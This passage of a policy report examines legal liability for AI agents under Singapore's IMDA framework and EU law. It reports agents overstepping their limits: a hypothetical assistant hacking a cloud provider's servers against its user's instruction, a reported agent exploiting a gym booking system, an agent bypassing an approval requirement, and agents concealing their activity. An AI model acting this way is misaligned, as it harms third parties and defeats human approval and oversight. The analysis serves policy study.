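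The comparison with dogs also suggests what to do before any harm occurs. Weinstock proposes digital "dog tags", which resemble the identifiers in OpenAI's paper but would also state what an agent has permission to do. If the July agents had carried such tags, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI as soon as it found them, although an agent that hides its activity has reason to remove its tag.

Weinstock suggests treating an agent that nobody can trace somewhat like a corporation, which can be liable in its own right. An agent with no assets couldn't pay its victims, so the money would have to come from elsewhere, such as an industry-funded insurance pool or a government compensation fund. A pool would make careful developers pay for careless ones unless it charged each developer according to its record. The experts on Keith's panel also doubted that anyone could price the risk well, partly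 because different companies' systems may share weaknesses, which could lead many victims to claim at once.

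## Singapore's framework and its worked liability case

Singapore began with advice on preventing damage by agents, while American courts and lawmakers are mostly arguing about who should pay for it afterwards. Josephine Teo, the digital minister, launched a framework for organisations that use agents on 22 January 2026. Her ministry's statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), presents it as a way to set guardrails while leaving room for innovation. On 20 May, IMDA published an expanded version of the framework and a discussion paper on liability. In the paper, lawyers work through an invented case about an assistant that breaks into a company's servers.

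### What the framework asks for

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) addresses any organisation that deploys agents, whether it builds or buys them. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary but that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A court could still plausibly treat the framework as evidence of what a reasonable deployer would have done.

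IMDA divides its advice into four dimensions. The first is to assess and limit the risks before deployment. An organisation should consider how much damage a mistake could do, whether anyone could reverse it and how freely the agent chooses its own steps, then give the agent only the tools and data it needs. The second is to make people meaningfully accountable, by naming who is responsible for what and requiring approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions. Organisations should also check that reviewers are still paying attention. A reviewer who almost never rejects a request, or who answers within seconds, may be approving requests without reading them.

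The third part covers technical controls, including testing the whole workflow, releasing the agent gradually and monitoring it continuously. The fourth concerns users, who should know what the agent can do, what they are still responsible for and whom to contact if it malfunctions. Employees who use agents also need training, partly so that they can still do the job when the agent is unavailable.

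Most of these duties fall on the deployer. The framework covers providers largely through what deployers should demand from them, such as contract terms on security and performance, information about how the agent handles data, and records of the tools it used. If a provider can't supply these, the deployer should consider another product or a narrower use. The drug company MSD, for example, confines an agent built into a provider's software to that software by default. A dental clinic has less influence over a provider than MSD does, but it can still decide not to connect its patient records to the agent.

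Throughout the framework, IMDA prefers limits enforced by software over limits written in a prompt. For example, an organisation that doesn't want an agent to use a tool should remove the agent's access to it.

Version 1.5 drew on feedback from more than 60 companies. It added risks that arise when agents interact, including pricing agents that drift towards higher prices without anyone telling them to collude. It also made system complexity and reliance on outside suppliers separate risk factors, and recommended that organisations review an agent again when they change its model or tools. In October, IMDA followed with a kit for testing agents. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents*, the tests examine how an agent reached a result as well as whether the result was right.

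### Dayos and its IT tickets

The new version also contains company case studies, including one from Dayos, a Singapore firm that sells automation software. Dayos handed its own IT helpdesk to an agent. The switch took 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. Before the switch, Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

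| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the request with the person who made it |
| 30% | Corrections to accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 10% | Security changes, updates to live systems | Nothing |

With 1,000 requests a month, engineers would review 300 proposals and handle 100 requests themselves. They would not be involved in the other 600, but a reviewer would audit a sample of those biweekly. This is a much better use of attention than asking someone to approve all 1,000.

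However, the scheme depends on sorting requests correctly. Dayos treats access requests as fully reversible, but if the agent gives the wrong employee access to the payroll, that employee may read everyone's salary before Dayos withdraws the access. The agent also judges how urgent and complex each request is, so it could handle a request itself when it should send it to an engineer. The case study reports the savings but no error rate.

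Even a well-run scheme doesn't settle who compensates an outsider. Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, told Parliament in November that "Agents can act for us, but they cannot answer for us", according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). Lau wanted every agent to have someone behind it who answers for it. It is hard to decide who that should be when several parties had some control.

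### Alice and the midnight class

IMDA put this problem to a working group of more than 20 people from law firms, universities, government and industry, who met between March and May 2026. The group included staff of OpenAI, Google and Meta, but nobody from a consumer organisation. The resulting paper concentrates on civil liability and makes no specific policy recommendations, as Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA issues discussion paper on legal responsibility for AI agents* (2026) notes.

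In the group's hypothetical case, Alice uses a personal assistant from Company Y that can operate a web browser as a person would. Y warns in its terms that the agent may take unexpected actions and makes users responsible for them. Alice keeps her name, phone number and card details, with a payment limit, in a document hosted by the cloud provider Z, and gives the agent a secure link to it. With each new task, she tells the agent to ask before doing anything sensitive or high-impact.

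One day Alice asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent can't open the document and breaks into Z's servers. Z suffers more downtime and loses money, and the agent accidentally makes other customers' documents public. Criminals use some of the leaked data for identity theft. The agent's written reasoning shows that it recognised the break-in as a high-impact action and would normally have asked Alice first, but it expected her to be asleep and the class to fill up.

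A milder case followed a few months later. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* describes an Australian, Andrew, who asked an agent to get him into a morning class. The agent exploited a flaw in the booking software to reserve places months further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed the person at the top of a waiting list, which moved Andrew from fourth to third, and then couldn't put that person back. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* reports no charges, and explains that the relevant Australian offences require proof that the accused knew the access or change was unauthorised. The person removed from the list lost very little, but Z and the victims of identity theft would want compensation.

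### Duties that follow control

The group started from what each party controlled, then asked what reasonable care would have meant within that area.

| Party | What it controls | Reasonable care in Alice's case |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training and the model's own safeguards | Train the model to follow instructions and avoid illegal acts, and disclose how reliably it asks for confirmation |
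| Tool provider | How the browser tool works and who may use it | Perhaps block sites known to be harmful |
| Company Y | The agent's design, tools and approval features | Test for disobedience and illegal acts, build in human oversight, and disclose the remaining risks |
| Alice | Her goals, instructions and approvals | Tell the agent to ask first, and perhaps watch it |
| Z | The security of its own servers | Meet industry standards, and perhaps keep agents out |
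| Z's other customers | Where they store their documents | Nothing more |

As in other AI supply chains, developers have the most control over the model but know the least about how people will use it. Some members therefore expected developers to guard only against general risks, and businesses closer to where the model is used to handle specific ones. Others thought developers should do more because of their control.

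The tool provider has the easiest defence because its tool, like a keyboard, did what it was told to do. Z has a weaker defence than most bystanders because it runs a service that agents visit. The group wondered whether such companies should now take precautions specifically against agents, such as a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out. Z would then lose customers like Alice who want their agents to open their documents.

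Y probably had the best opportunity to prevent the break-in. Alice's rule existed only as text in a prompt, so the agent could weigh it against the risk of missing the class. IMDA's framework recommends refusing an action by default when the person who should approve it is unreachable. If Y had built that rule into the software around the model, the software would have refused the action by default because Alice was asleep.

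Even this might have failed. An approval screen can detect a payment fairly easily, but a break-in through a browser may consist of clicks and typing that look harmless one at a time. A list of permitted websites wouldn't have helped either, since Z's site would have been on it. Y could have cut off the agent after its first failed attempts to open the document, but that would have meant missing the class whenever a page was slow to load.

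### Whether anyone owed Z a duty

To claim negligence, Z would first have to show that it was owed a duty of care. The group agreed that carelessness by any of the parties could foreseeably harm Z and its customers. A leading Singapore case from 2007 also requires proximity, meaning a sufficiently close and direct relationship between the two sides.

Y had no dealings with Z. If Y owed Z a duty merely because its agent might reach Z's website, it would owe one to almost everyone with a website. Some members of IMDA's group replied that Y intends its product to be used at scale, and that people already expect software companies to keep their products secure. Control can also establish proximity, because a company that decides where and how an agent can act ought to consider the people it may affect. The group left the limits of such a duty open.

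The reply seems right for an agent that can browse the open internet. Y could have offered an assistant that worked only with partner gyms and restaurants, but it chose to give the assistant a browser. That choice makes it hard for Y to argue that it couldn't have had the owners of other websites in mind.

### What to expect of a non-technical user

Y sells its assistant to the general public, so the group suggested judging Alice by what a "reasonable non-technical user" would do. The group worried that dividing users by skill would become unwieldy, but noted that courts can vary the standard in a particular case, as they do for executive and non-executive company directors. Andrew, who works in the AI industry, might have to meet a higher standard than Alice.

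Alice did well by the proposed test. She repeated her safety instruction with each task, which most people would not remember to do. She could also have watched the agent, but the class opened at midnight and she was using the assistant so that she could sleep. Members doubted that users could constantly monitor a general-purpose agent, since it might do something unexpected at any moment.

Official advice has since become more demanding. On 6 November, IMDA and two other agencies told consumers not to rely solely on chat instructions to limit an agent and not to share card details with it, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore authorities urge strict limits on AI agent autonomy*. Alice relied solely on chat instructions and shared card details. The agencies also recommended setting limits in an app's settings, and warned that users remain responsible for their agents' actions and may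 be legally liable for them.

That still wouldn't make her liable to Z unless one of those lapses caused the break-in. A tighter card limit would have protected her money, but not Z's servers. A setting that stopped the agent from bypassing a failed login might have helped, if Y had offered one and she could have found it. It would be unreasonable to expect her to forbid hacking explicitly. Engadget's writer made the same point about Andrew, asking whether he was supposed to request a gym class without any hacking.

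### Foreseeing the unforeseeable

In negligence law, a duty arises only if some harm to the claimant is foreseeable, and the claimant can recover only for types of harm that were foreseeable. The exact way the harm comes about generally need not be. IMDA's example is a company whose trading agent steals from other people's accounts. The company might never have imagined the theft, but that is no defence, because it could foresee that a trading agent would lose people money.

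The answer for Alice depends on how broadly one describes the type of harm. Financial loss to someone is an obvious risk of an assistant with a credit card, but identity theft among strangers after a request to book a class is much less obvious. Some members saw the hack as an abnormal escalation from everyday errands, which would make the losses too remote. A claimant's lawyer will argue for the broad description and Y's lawyer for the narrow one, and the paper acknowledges that the line between type and method can be fine.

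Other members argued that everyone in the chain already knows that agents behave unpredictably, so whoever builds or uses one has foreseen that something unexpected may happen and has accepted the risk. Giving an agent more freedom is also a design choice.

Taken literally, that argument is too broad, because if "something unexpected may go wrong" counts as a type of harm, no loss is ever too remote and the test no longer limits liability. The group noted that foreseeability would remain a problem without a more specific type of harm. But the argument works well in a narrower form that requires developers and providers to foresee the kinds of misbehaviour agents have already shown.

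The narrower form already had some support when the group met. One member described an agent that had fixed a bug and needed the head of engineering to approve the change. The head was off work in another time zone, so the agent bypassed the approval requirement and released the fix. Since then, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed that their AI had hacked other organisations, The Straits Times reports. In early 2026 Y could perhaps have called Alice's case a freak event. A provider releasing a similar assistant now would find that much harder, because an accident once considered too remote could now be foreseeable.

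### Proving what went wrong

Even if a court accepts that Y owed Z a duty and that the harm was foreseeable, Z must still show whose carelessness caused it. The break-in could have resulted from the model's training, Y's design, Alice's wording or a combination. The best evidence is probably the agent's written reasoning, which mentions Alice's instruction and then sets it aside. That helps Alice, because it suggests that better wording would have made no difference. But Y could dispute this evidence, since written reasoning isn't always accurate.

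Z can ask experts to examine the ordinary code around the model, if it can afford them and Y hands the code over. The model is harder to assess because nobody can say definitively how much training data would have been enough, or whether the data represented real conditions well. Some members regarded these as familiar difficulties that courts could handle case by case. Others thought agents were a unique case. The group suggested cheaper tribunals for disputes about AI, duties to keep records, and presumptions that would make a defendant disprove fault. Of these, a presumption would help Z most, since Y holds the records.

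A court may also need to decide what a party to a contract knew when only its software was acting. In *Quoine v B2C2*, decided in Singapore in 2020, a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led trading programs to make deals at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange tried to reverse the trades as an obvious mistake. The majority looked at what the other party's programmer had known when writing the program, found no knowledge of the mistake and let the trades stand. A dissenting judge would have asked whether any reasonable trader would have seen an error.

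The majority's method suits a program that follows fixed rules. Applied to Alice's assistant, it would mean looking to a programmer who never thought about Z, and a company could escape responsibility because its agent did something nobody had considered. The dissenting approach avoids that result but leaves businesses less certain that a deal will stand.

### How strict liability would work

Strict liability would spare Z most of these arguments. IMDA's group considered making a defined set of companies, such as the model developer, the system provider and the deployer, liable together. As in the earlier hotel example, a victim could claim from any of them. The companies would then divide the cost according to how much control each had.

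Suppose, using invented numbers, that Z loses $60,000 and ten of its customers lose $4,000 each, for a total of $100,000. Y pays all of it. A court later decides that the model developer should bear 30%, so Y recovers $30,000 from the developer. The victims don't have to wait for that second dispute, which could be long and technical, to be paid.

The law could also specify in advance which company pays first. The group mentioned choosing it by financial strength or by closeness to the harm, but these criteria can favor different companies. Y is closer to Alice, but if Y is a start-up with $20,000 in the bank, the victims would recover more from the model developer.

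Members who opposed strict liability worried about how far it would extend. The law has traditionally kept it for defective products and dangerous activities, where the possible harm has some natural limit. An agent with a browser can cause losses almost anywhere, and firms might stay out of the market rather than accept an open-ended risk. Some members saw a precedent for strict liability in *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case from the 1860s in which a reservoir's owner had to pay for flooding a neighbour's mine despite not being at fault. Others didn't want to treat assistants that book restaurants as dangerous things.

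Limits on strict liability would reduce the risk for companies but leave victims with less compensation. With a cap of $50,000, half the loss in the example would go uncompensated. The group also mentioned limiting liability by the number of steps, or "hops", from the agent. If Z is one hop away and its customers are two, Z would recover its $60,000 under a one-hop rule and the victims of identity theft would get nothing, although they had even less chance than Z to protect themselves. Restricting strict liability to high-risk uses or to products sold to consumers would leave fewer arbitrary gaps, but somebody would have to decide whether a personal assistant is high-risk.

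### Careful and careless firms

Another objection was that strict liability treats a company that invested in testing and safeguards the same as one that didn't, which removes the reward for care. Some members answered that a careful company still chose to release a product it knew was unpredictable, so its care shouldn't excuse it.

The objection is correct about any single accident but misleading over a year. Suppose two providers each handle a million tasks a year, and each accident costs outsiders $100,000. The careless provider has ten accidents. The careful one spends $300,000 on testing and has two. Under strict liability, the careless provider pays $1 million in damages and the careful one pays $200,000, so even with the cost of testing, the careful provider spends $500,000 less.

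Under negligence, the careful provider pays only for its testing, and victims bear the $200,000 from its two accidents. The careless provider still pays $1 million only if every victim can prove fault. If one in five can, it pays $200,000, less than the cost of testing. The group expected fault to be hard to prove, so strict liability may well reward care more reliably than negligence does.

This defence has two weaknesses. One very large claim could bankrupt a careful start-up long before its better record saved it any money. And if companies share liability, a careful one may have to cover the share of a careless partner that can't pay. Insurance or a cap on liability would help with the first problem, and the second is a reason to limit which companies share liability.

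Members also feared that users would become careless if companies always paid. Alice would still have reason to be careful with her own card and data, which are most of what she can protect. A rule could also make an exception for a user who told an agent to break in or who ignored a clear warning.

### What disclaimers can do

Y's terms make Alice responsible for whatever the agent does. Several members worried that every company in the chain would use such a clause, leaving all the risk with the user, who knows least about it. Singapore law already limits disclaimers in some cases, but the group was unsure whether those limits go far enough.

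Z and its customers never agreed to Y's terms, so the clause doesn't bind them. It could still weaken their claim against Y, because a court could take Y's refusal to accept responsibility as a sign that Y owed them no duty, or only a narrow one. The clause also doesn't give Z a claim against Alice, who would be liable in negligence only if she had been careless herself. The victims could therefore bear the loss, even though the disclaimer appears to move it from Y to Alice.

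Warnings can be useful when they are specific. A warning that an agent "may sometimes take unexpected actions" doesn't help Alice decide what to do. If Y had disclosed that the agent went ahead without permission in, say, three of every 100 tests where the user didn't answer, she might have booked the class herself. Specific warnings are difficult to write for general-purpose agents because no list can cover everything people will ask them to do. But a provider can test across many tasks how an agent behaves when its user is unreachable, and the group wanted developers to disclose similar figures to the companies that build on their models.

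### Harm when everyone took care

Most of the group thought that existing contract and negligence law could deal with many cases, though at a high cost to claimants. The remaining gap is accidents that happen even though everyone took care, as in the earlier dental clinic example. There, Alice gave a sensible instruction, Z met industry standards, and Y and the model developer may have tested the agent thoroughly. Negligence law would again leave the victims with the loss. Singapore's product liability rules don't fill the gap because they are narrow and, unlike the EU's new directive, don't cover losses from AI.

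Singapore's government has so far relied on existing rules while it reviews them. CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* reports that Tan Kiat How, another senior minister of state, would welcome leading AI companies taking responsibility when their systems cause harm. Z could not enforce anything based on that statement.

IMDA lists several factors for deciding who should bear such a loss, without ranking them. They include how clearly companies disclosed the agent's limits, how far contracts may shift the risk, whether it was reasonable to rely on the agent, whether those who carry the risk also receive the benefits, and what insurance exists.

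The factors about disclosure, contracts and reliance fit a dispute between Alice and Y. They barely apply to Z's customers, who saw no warning, signed no contract and did not rely on an agent. The distribution of benefits matters more for them. Y and the model developer earn money from the assistant, and Alice gets her errands done, while the identity-theft victims gain nothing. That favours making the companies pay even when they were careful, and letting them recover the cost through their prices. If the assistant had a million subscribers and caused ten such accidents a year at $100,000 each, the cost would be $1 per subscriber per year. Nobody yet has the accident records to tell whether the real figure would be closer to $1 or $100, and an insurer would need to know that before selling Y a policy.

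## The European Union: duties divided between providers and deployers

Singapore's framework for agents is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act makes many of the same precautions compulsory and divides them among companies according to their roles. Regulators can fine a company that neglects its duties even if no harm results. The Act doesn't compensate victims, who have to rely on other laws, including a new directive on product liability.

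### A hiring assistant and three companies

Suppose a start-up builds a hiring assistant on a large developer's model and sells it to a hotel chain. The assistant reads applications, ranks the candidates and invites the highest-ranked to interview. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that the AI Act regulates the model and the agent separately, and that different companies can be responsible for them.

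| Company | Role under the Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, respect copyright and summarise the training data |
| Start-up | Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, design for human oversight, write technical documentation, confirm before sale that the system meets the Act's requirements, and register it |
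| Hotel chain | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the assistant, keep its logs, and tell applicants and staff about it |

The start-up has the heaviest duties because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, along with areas such as education, policing and access to essential services. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, which summarises draft guidelines from the European Commission, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, so these duties apply even if a recruiter makes the final decision. Linked agents also count as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about someone. The start-up therefore couldn't avoid these duties by having one agent score the candidates and another send the invitations. An assistant that only scheduled interviews would probably not be high-risk.

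The developer mostly has to provide information, unless its model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. In that case it must also test the model, protect it from theft, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code helps such developers comply. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that they should divide responsibility internally into four parts: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance. This helps with the problem of many hands inside one company, but not with dividing responsibility between the developer, the start-up and the hotel chain.

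### Which duties apply now

The start-up and the hotel chain don't yet have to meet any of the high-risk duties. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready, which would have made compliance more expensive than lawmakers had expected.

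| Applies from | Rules |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the most harmful practices, and training for staff who use AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties and most enforcement powers |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

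For now, the main requirement for the hiring assistant is that applicants who chat with it are told it is an AI system. The provider has to build in that notice, as The Brussels Times' *EU sets timeline for AI transparency rules as deepfake scrutiny escalates* explains. The Omnibus also weakened the training duty. Companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that this understanding is sufficient.

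The high-risk duties won't cover every hiring assistant on the market, even in December 2027. If the start-up first sells its assistant in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to release products before the deadline and then avoid improving them. The exemption may not last long for agents because companies update them often, but it is unclear whether replacing the underlying model would count as a significant change.

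Supervision is also split between the Commission's AI Office, which supervises the model, and national authorities, which supervise the start-up and the hotel chain. If the model developer had built the hiring assistant itself, the AI Office would supervise it as the provider of both, but a national authority would still supervise the hotel chain. Enforcement against model developers has begun. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

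### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25 of the Act, the hotel chain can take on the start-up's duties in three ways. It could put its own brand on the assistant, although a contract can leave the duties with the start-up. It could substantially modify the assistant, perhaps by adding a tool that scores video interviews. Or it could give a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk.

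The last of these is the easiest to do by accident. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) warns that a company that uses a general-purpose AI tool to build an agent for sifting CVs can become a provider without having developed any AI itself. The hotel chain would then have to carry out a risk assessment and write technical documentation for software whose inner workings it has never seen.

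The Omnibus requires the original provider to help a customer that turns its system into a high-risk one. The provider must supply technical documentation, explain the system's known limitations and failure modes, and give enough access for testing. Regulators will be able to fine a provider that refuses. These duties don't apply if the provider clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A cautious software company can therefore write that into its terms, and a customer that ignores it becomes responsible for everything, with no right to assistance.

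Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose system counts as high-risk from the start if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. A company whose advertisements show its assistant choosing job candidates can't rely on small print that rules out recruitment. This is a sensible way to stop providers from passing on their duties while profiting from high-risk uses. But the hotel chain may have to compare the advertisements with the terms of service to find out which company is the provider. The guidelines are also neither final nor binding.

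### Where agents strain the scheme

According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, agents are not a separate legal category, and the existing rules for models and systems cover them. A model's autonomy and use of tools can also count towards classifying it as a systemic risk. The Commission calls its views preliminary and is funding work on how to test agents' safety. The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes that describe which technologies a certification body is competent to assess.

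An agent's purpose can change while it is running, which makes the Act difficult to apply. Suppose the hotel chain has an assistant that only schedules interviews, and a manager types, "Offer the slots to the ten strongest applicants." The assistant now has to rank people, so the manager's request may have made it a high-risk system and the hotel chain its provider. The Act requires a provider to assess such a system before anyone uses it, which is impossible if the new use begins as soon as the manager presses enter.

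It is even less clear what happens if the manager only asks the scheduling assistant to fill a vacancy by Friday and the assistant decides to rank the applicants, because no person chose the high-risk use. The provider could prevent this by having the assistant refuse ranking requests or by denying it access to application files. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could settle when an instruction changes a system's purpose.

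Outside tools raise a similar problem. The provider of a high-risk system must agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs to comply. The Omnibus added AI models to this rule and made breaches punishable by fines. But if the hiring assistant finds a background-checking service online and uses it a second later, there is no time for a written agreement. The start-up could restrict the assistant to suppliers it already has agreements with, though this would make the assistant somewhat less useful. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) argues more generally that real supply chains are often much more complex and dynamic than the Act's fixed roles.

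In a blog post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Srinivasan explains that when agents from different companies pass work to one another, the deployer may not know after an accident which of them acted, and a court can't divide the blame without a record of each handover. Srinivasan wants lawmakers to require such records and suggests that the law could presume the developer of the coordinating agent is primarily responsible unless the developer can show otherwise. This would give victims one obvious company to sue, but in the hiring example that company would be the 12-person start-up.

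Human oversight is harder when an agent acts faster than people can check. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a three-day workshop with 30 experts. Its conditions for effective oversight resemble Passi and Singh's, with an added procedure for escalating and correcting problems. These conditions are based on expert judgment rather than a test of what works, but they show how the provider's and deployer's duties depend on each other.

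Suppose the hiring assistant processes 400 applications overnight, emails 390 rejections and shows the recruiter a shortlist of ten. Reading the rejected applications at three minutes each would take 19.5 hours, and the applicants would already have their emails. The hotel chain has assigned a competent person, but the start-up's design gives that person little chance to stop a wrong rejection. If the assistant held rejections for a day, the recruiter could check a random 40 of them in two hours. The recruiter can't do this unless the start-up builds in the delay and the hotel chain sets aside the two hours.

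The recruiter might also need records that another company holds, such as the background-checking service's reasons for flagging someone. Fuller records would help but would contain more of the applicants' private information. Jenkins and colleagues suggest giving different people access to different parts of the records and keeping routine data for less time than evidence of an incident.

### Reliefs for small firms

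The Act already had lighter rules for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), and the Omnibus extended several of them to a new category of somewhat larger companies, called small mid-caps. An SME has fewer than 250 employees and meets a financial limit, such as a turnover of no more than €50 million. A small mid-cap has fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million.

| Relief | Before the Omnibus | After the Omnibus |
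|---|---|---|
| Simplified technical documentation | SMEs | SMEs and small mid-caps |
| Simplified quality management | Firms with fewer than 10 employees | All SMEs without partner or linked companies |
| Lower maximum fines | SMEs | SMEs, and small mid-caps except for banned practices |

For most breaches, the maximum fine for a large company is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For the companies in the last row, it is the lower of the two, so a start-up with a turnover of €1 million risks at most €30,000. The change for mid-caps lowers the maximum for a growing company with 300 employees and a turnover of €60 million from €15 million to €1.8 million.

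These relief measures reduce paperwork and penalties, but they don't remove the duties. The start-up must still manage the risk that its assistant treats some applicants unfairly, and its small size doesn't make that technically easier. The measures also help small providers more than small deployers. A hotel with eight employees must still oversee its hiring assistant, though it would benefit from the lower fines.

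### What the new Product Liability Directive covers

The new Product Liability Directive replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. As Jenkins and colleagues note, it clarifies that software, including AI, can be a product. Liability is strict, and a product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. A company that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm from that behaviour. California similarly bans blaming an AI's autonomy.

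A victim of a defective agent could sue the system provider as the manufacturer. The model developer could also be liable if its model, as a component, made the agent defective. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative, and sometimes a distributor that fails to name one of them. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control becomes liable as its manufacturer, but a deployer does not take on that liability merely by using the agent.

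Claimants also get help with evidence. Once they have shown that their claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant records, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if the company doesn't disclose them, if the product didn't meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can still try to rebut these presumptions.

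The AI Act could therefore help victims indirectly, since a provider that broke its safety duties would find it harder to deny that its product was defective. For high-risk systems, the Omnibus delays both these duties and the help they could give victims.

The directive's main weakness for users of agents is that it covers a narrow range of losses. Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. If the earlier examples had happened in the EU after the new rules took effect, almost no one would have been compensated under the directive.

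| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A plane ticket the user didn't want | No, purely financial |
| PocketOS's deleted database | No, business data |
| The dental patient's lost day of pay | No, purely financial |
| Identity theft after Alice's agent exposed documents | No, financial loss and breach of privacy |
| An applicant rejected because of discrimination | No |
| Family photos that an agent deletes | Yes |
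| A flat that floods because an agent turned off the heating | Yes |

The company that built the agent can avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, though member states can restrict that defence. A larger manufacturer that uses a small company's software can also agree not to recover damages from that company, but the victim can still sue the small company directly.

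Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. If a state misses that deadline, victims there generally can't rely on the directive against a private company, so existing national rules apply until the state acts.

A separate AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped people whose claims depend on proving fault. Under it, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after concluding that agreement was unlikely. The rejected job applicant must therefore use other laws. EU equality law offers some help, because the employer must disprove discrimination once the applicant establishes facts that suggest it.

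### Why weak rules downstream can backfire

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to study what happens when a regulator sets safety requirements for different companies in the supply chain. In their model, a general-purpose developer creates the technology and a specialist, such as the hiring start-up, adapts it. The game has five steps:

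1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for one or both companies.
2. The companies agree how to split the revenue, with a share δ going to the developer.
3. The developer brings the technology to safety level β₀, at a cost of c₀β₀².
4. The specialist raises it to β₁, at a cost of c₁(β₁ − β₀)².
5. The finished product earns rβ₁.

The developer's profit is δrβ₁ − c₀β₀², and the specialist's is (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)². Either company can pull out, leaving both with nothing. The model assumes that each company maximises its own profit and can predict the other's response, that neither can evade the rules, and that safer products earn more.

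Suppose c₀, c₁ and r are all 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each adds 0.25 and the product reaches a safety level of 0.50. The developer invests because, if it did nothing, the specialist would still add only 0.25, and the less safe product would earn the developer less.

Suppose the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49, just below the 0.50 the companies already reach. The developer can now do nothing and leave all the work to the specialist. The specialist earns 0.245 and spends about 0.240, so it stays in business with almost no profit. The developer's profit rises, and safety falls to 0.49. The table gives the results of this and other rules, calculated from Laufer and colleagues' formulas.

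| Minimum safety level | Developer's safety work | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Specialist 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Developer 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Developer 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In this example, any minimum for the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe, by up to a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any revenue split that gives each company a share, some weak minimum of this kind reduces safety. The effect also appeared in simulations where companies could invest in performance as well as safety.

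A strict rule for the specialist alone makes the product safer, but the developer can then do just enough to keep the specialist from pulling out, which leaves the specialist with no profit. Rules for both companies give the best result in the table. Both earn more than they would without regulation, because each benefits from the other's work. A promise alone wouldn't achieve this, since the specialist would gain by doing less once the developer had finished, like the firms that skip code checks.

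The AI Act has rules for both the model developer and the start-up that builds on the model, but for hiring they are uneven. The start-up has to make its assistant safe enough for recruitment, while the developer of an ordinary model mostly has to provide information. If the technical standards for high-risk systems turned out weaker than what companies already do, the developer might leave more of the safety work to the start-up. The Omnibus's duty to cooperate would lower the start-up's costs for that work. In the model of developers and specialists, however, the developer's incentive to shift work to the specialist is removed by a minimum standard for the developer's own work, not by lowering the specialist's costs.

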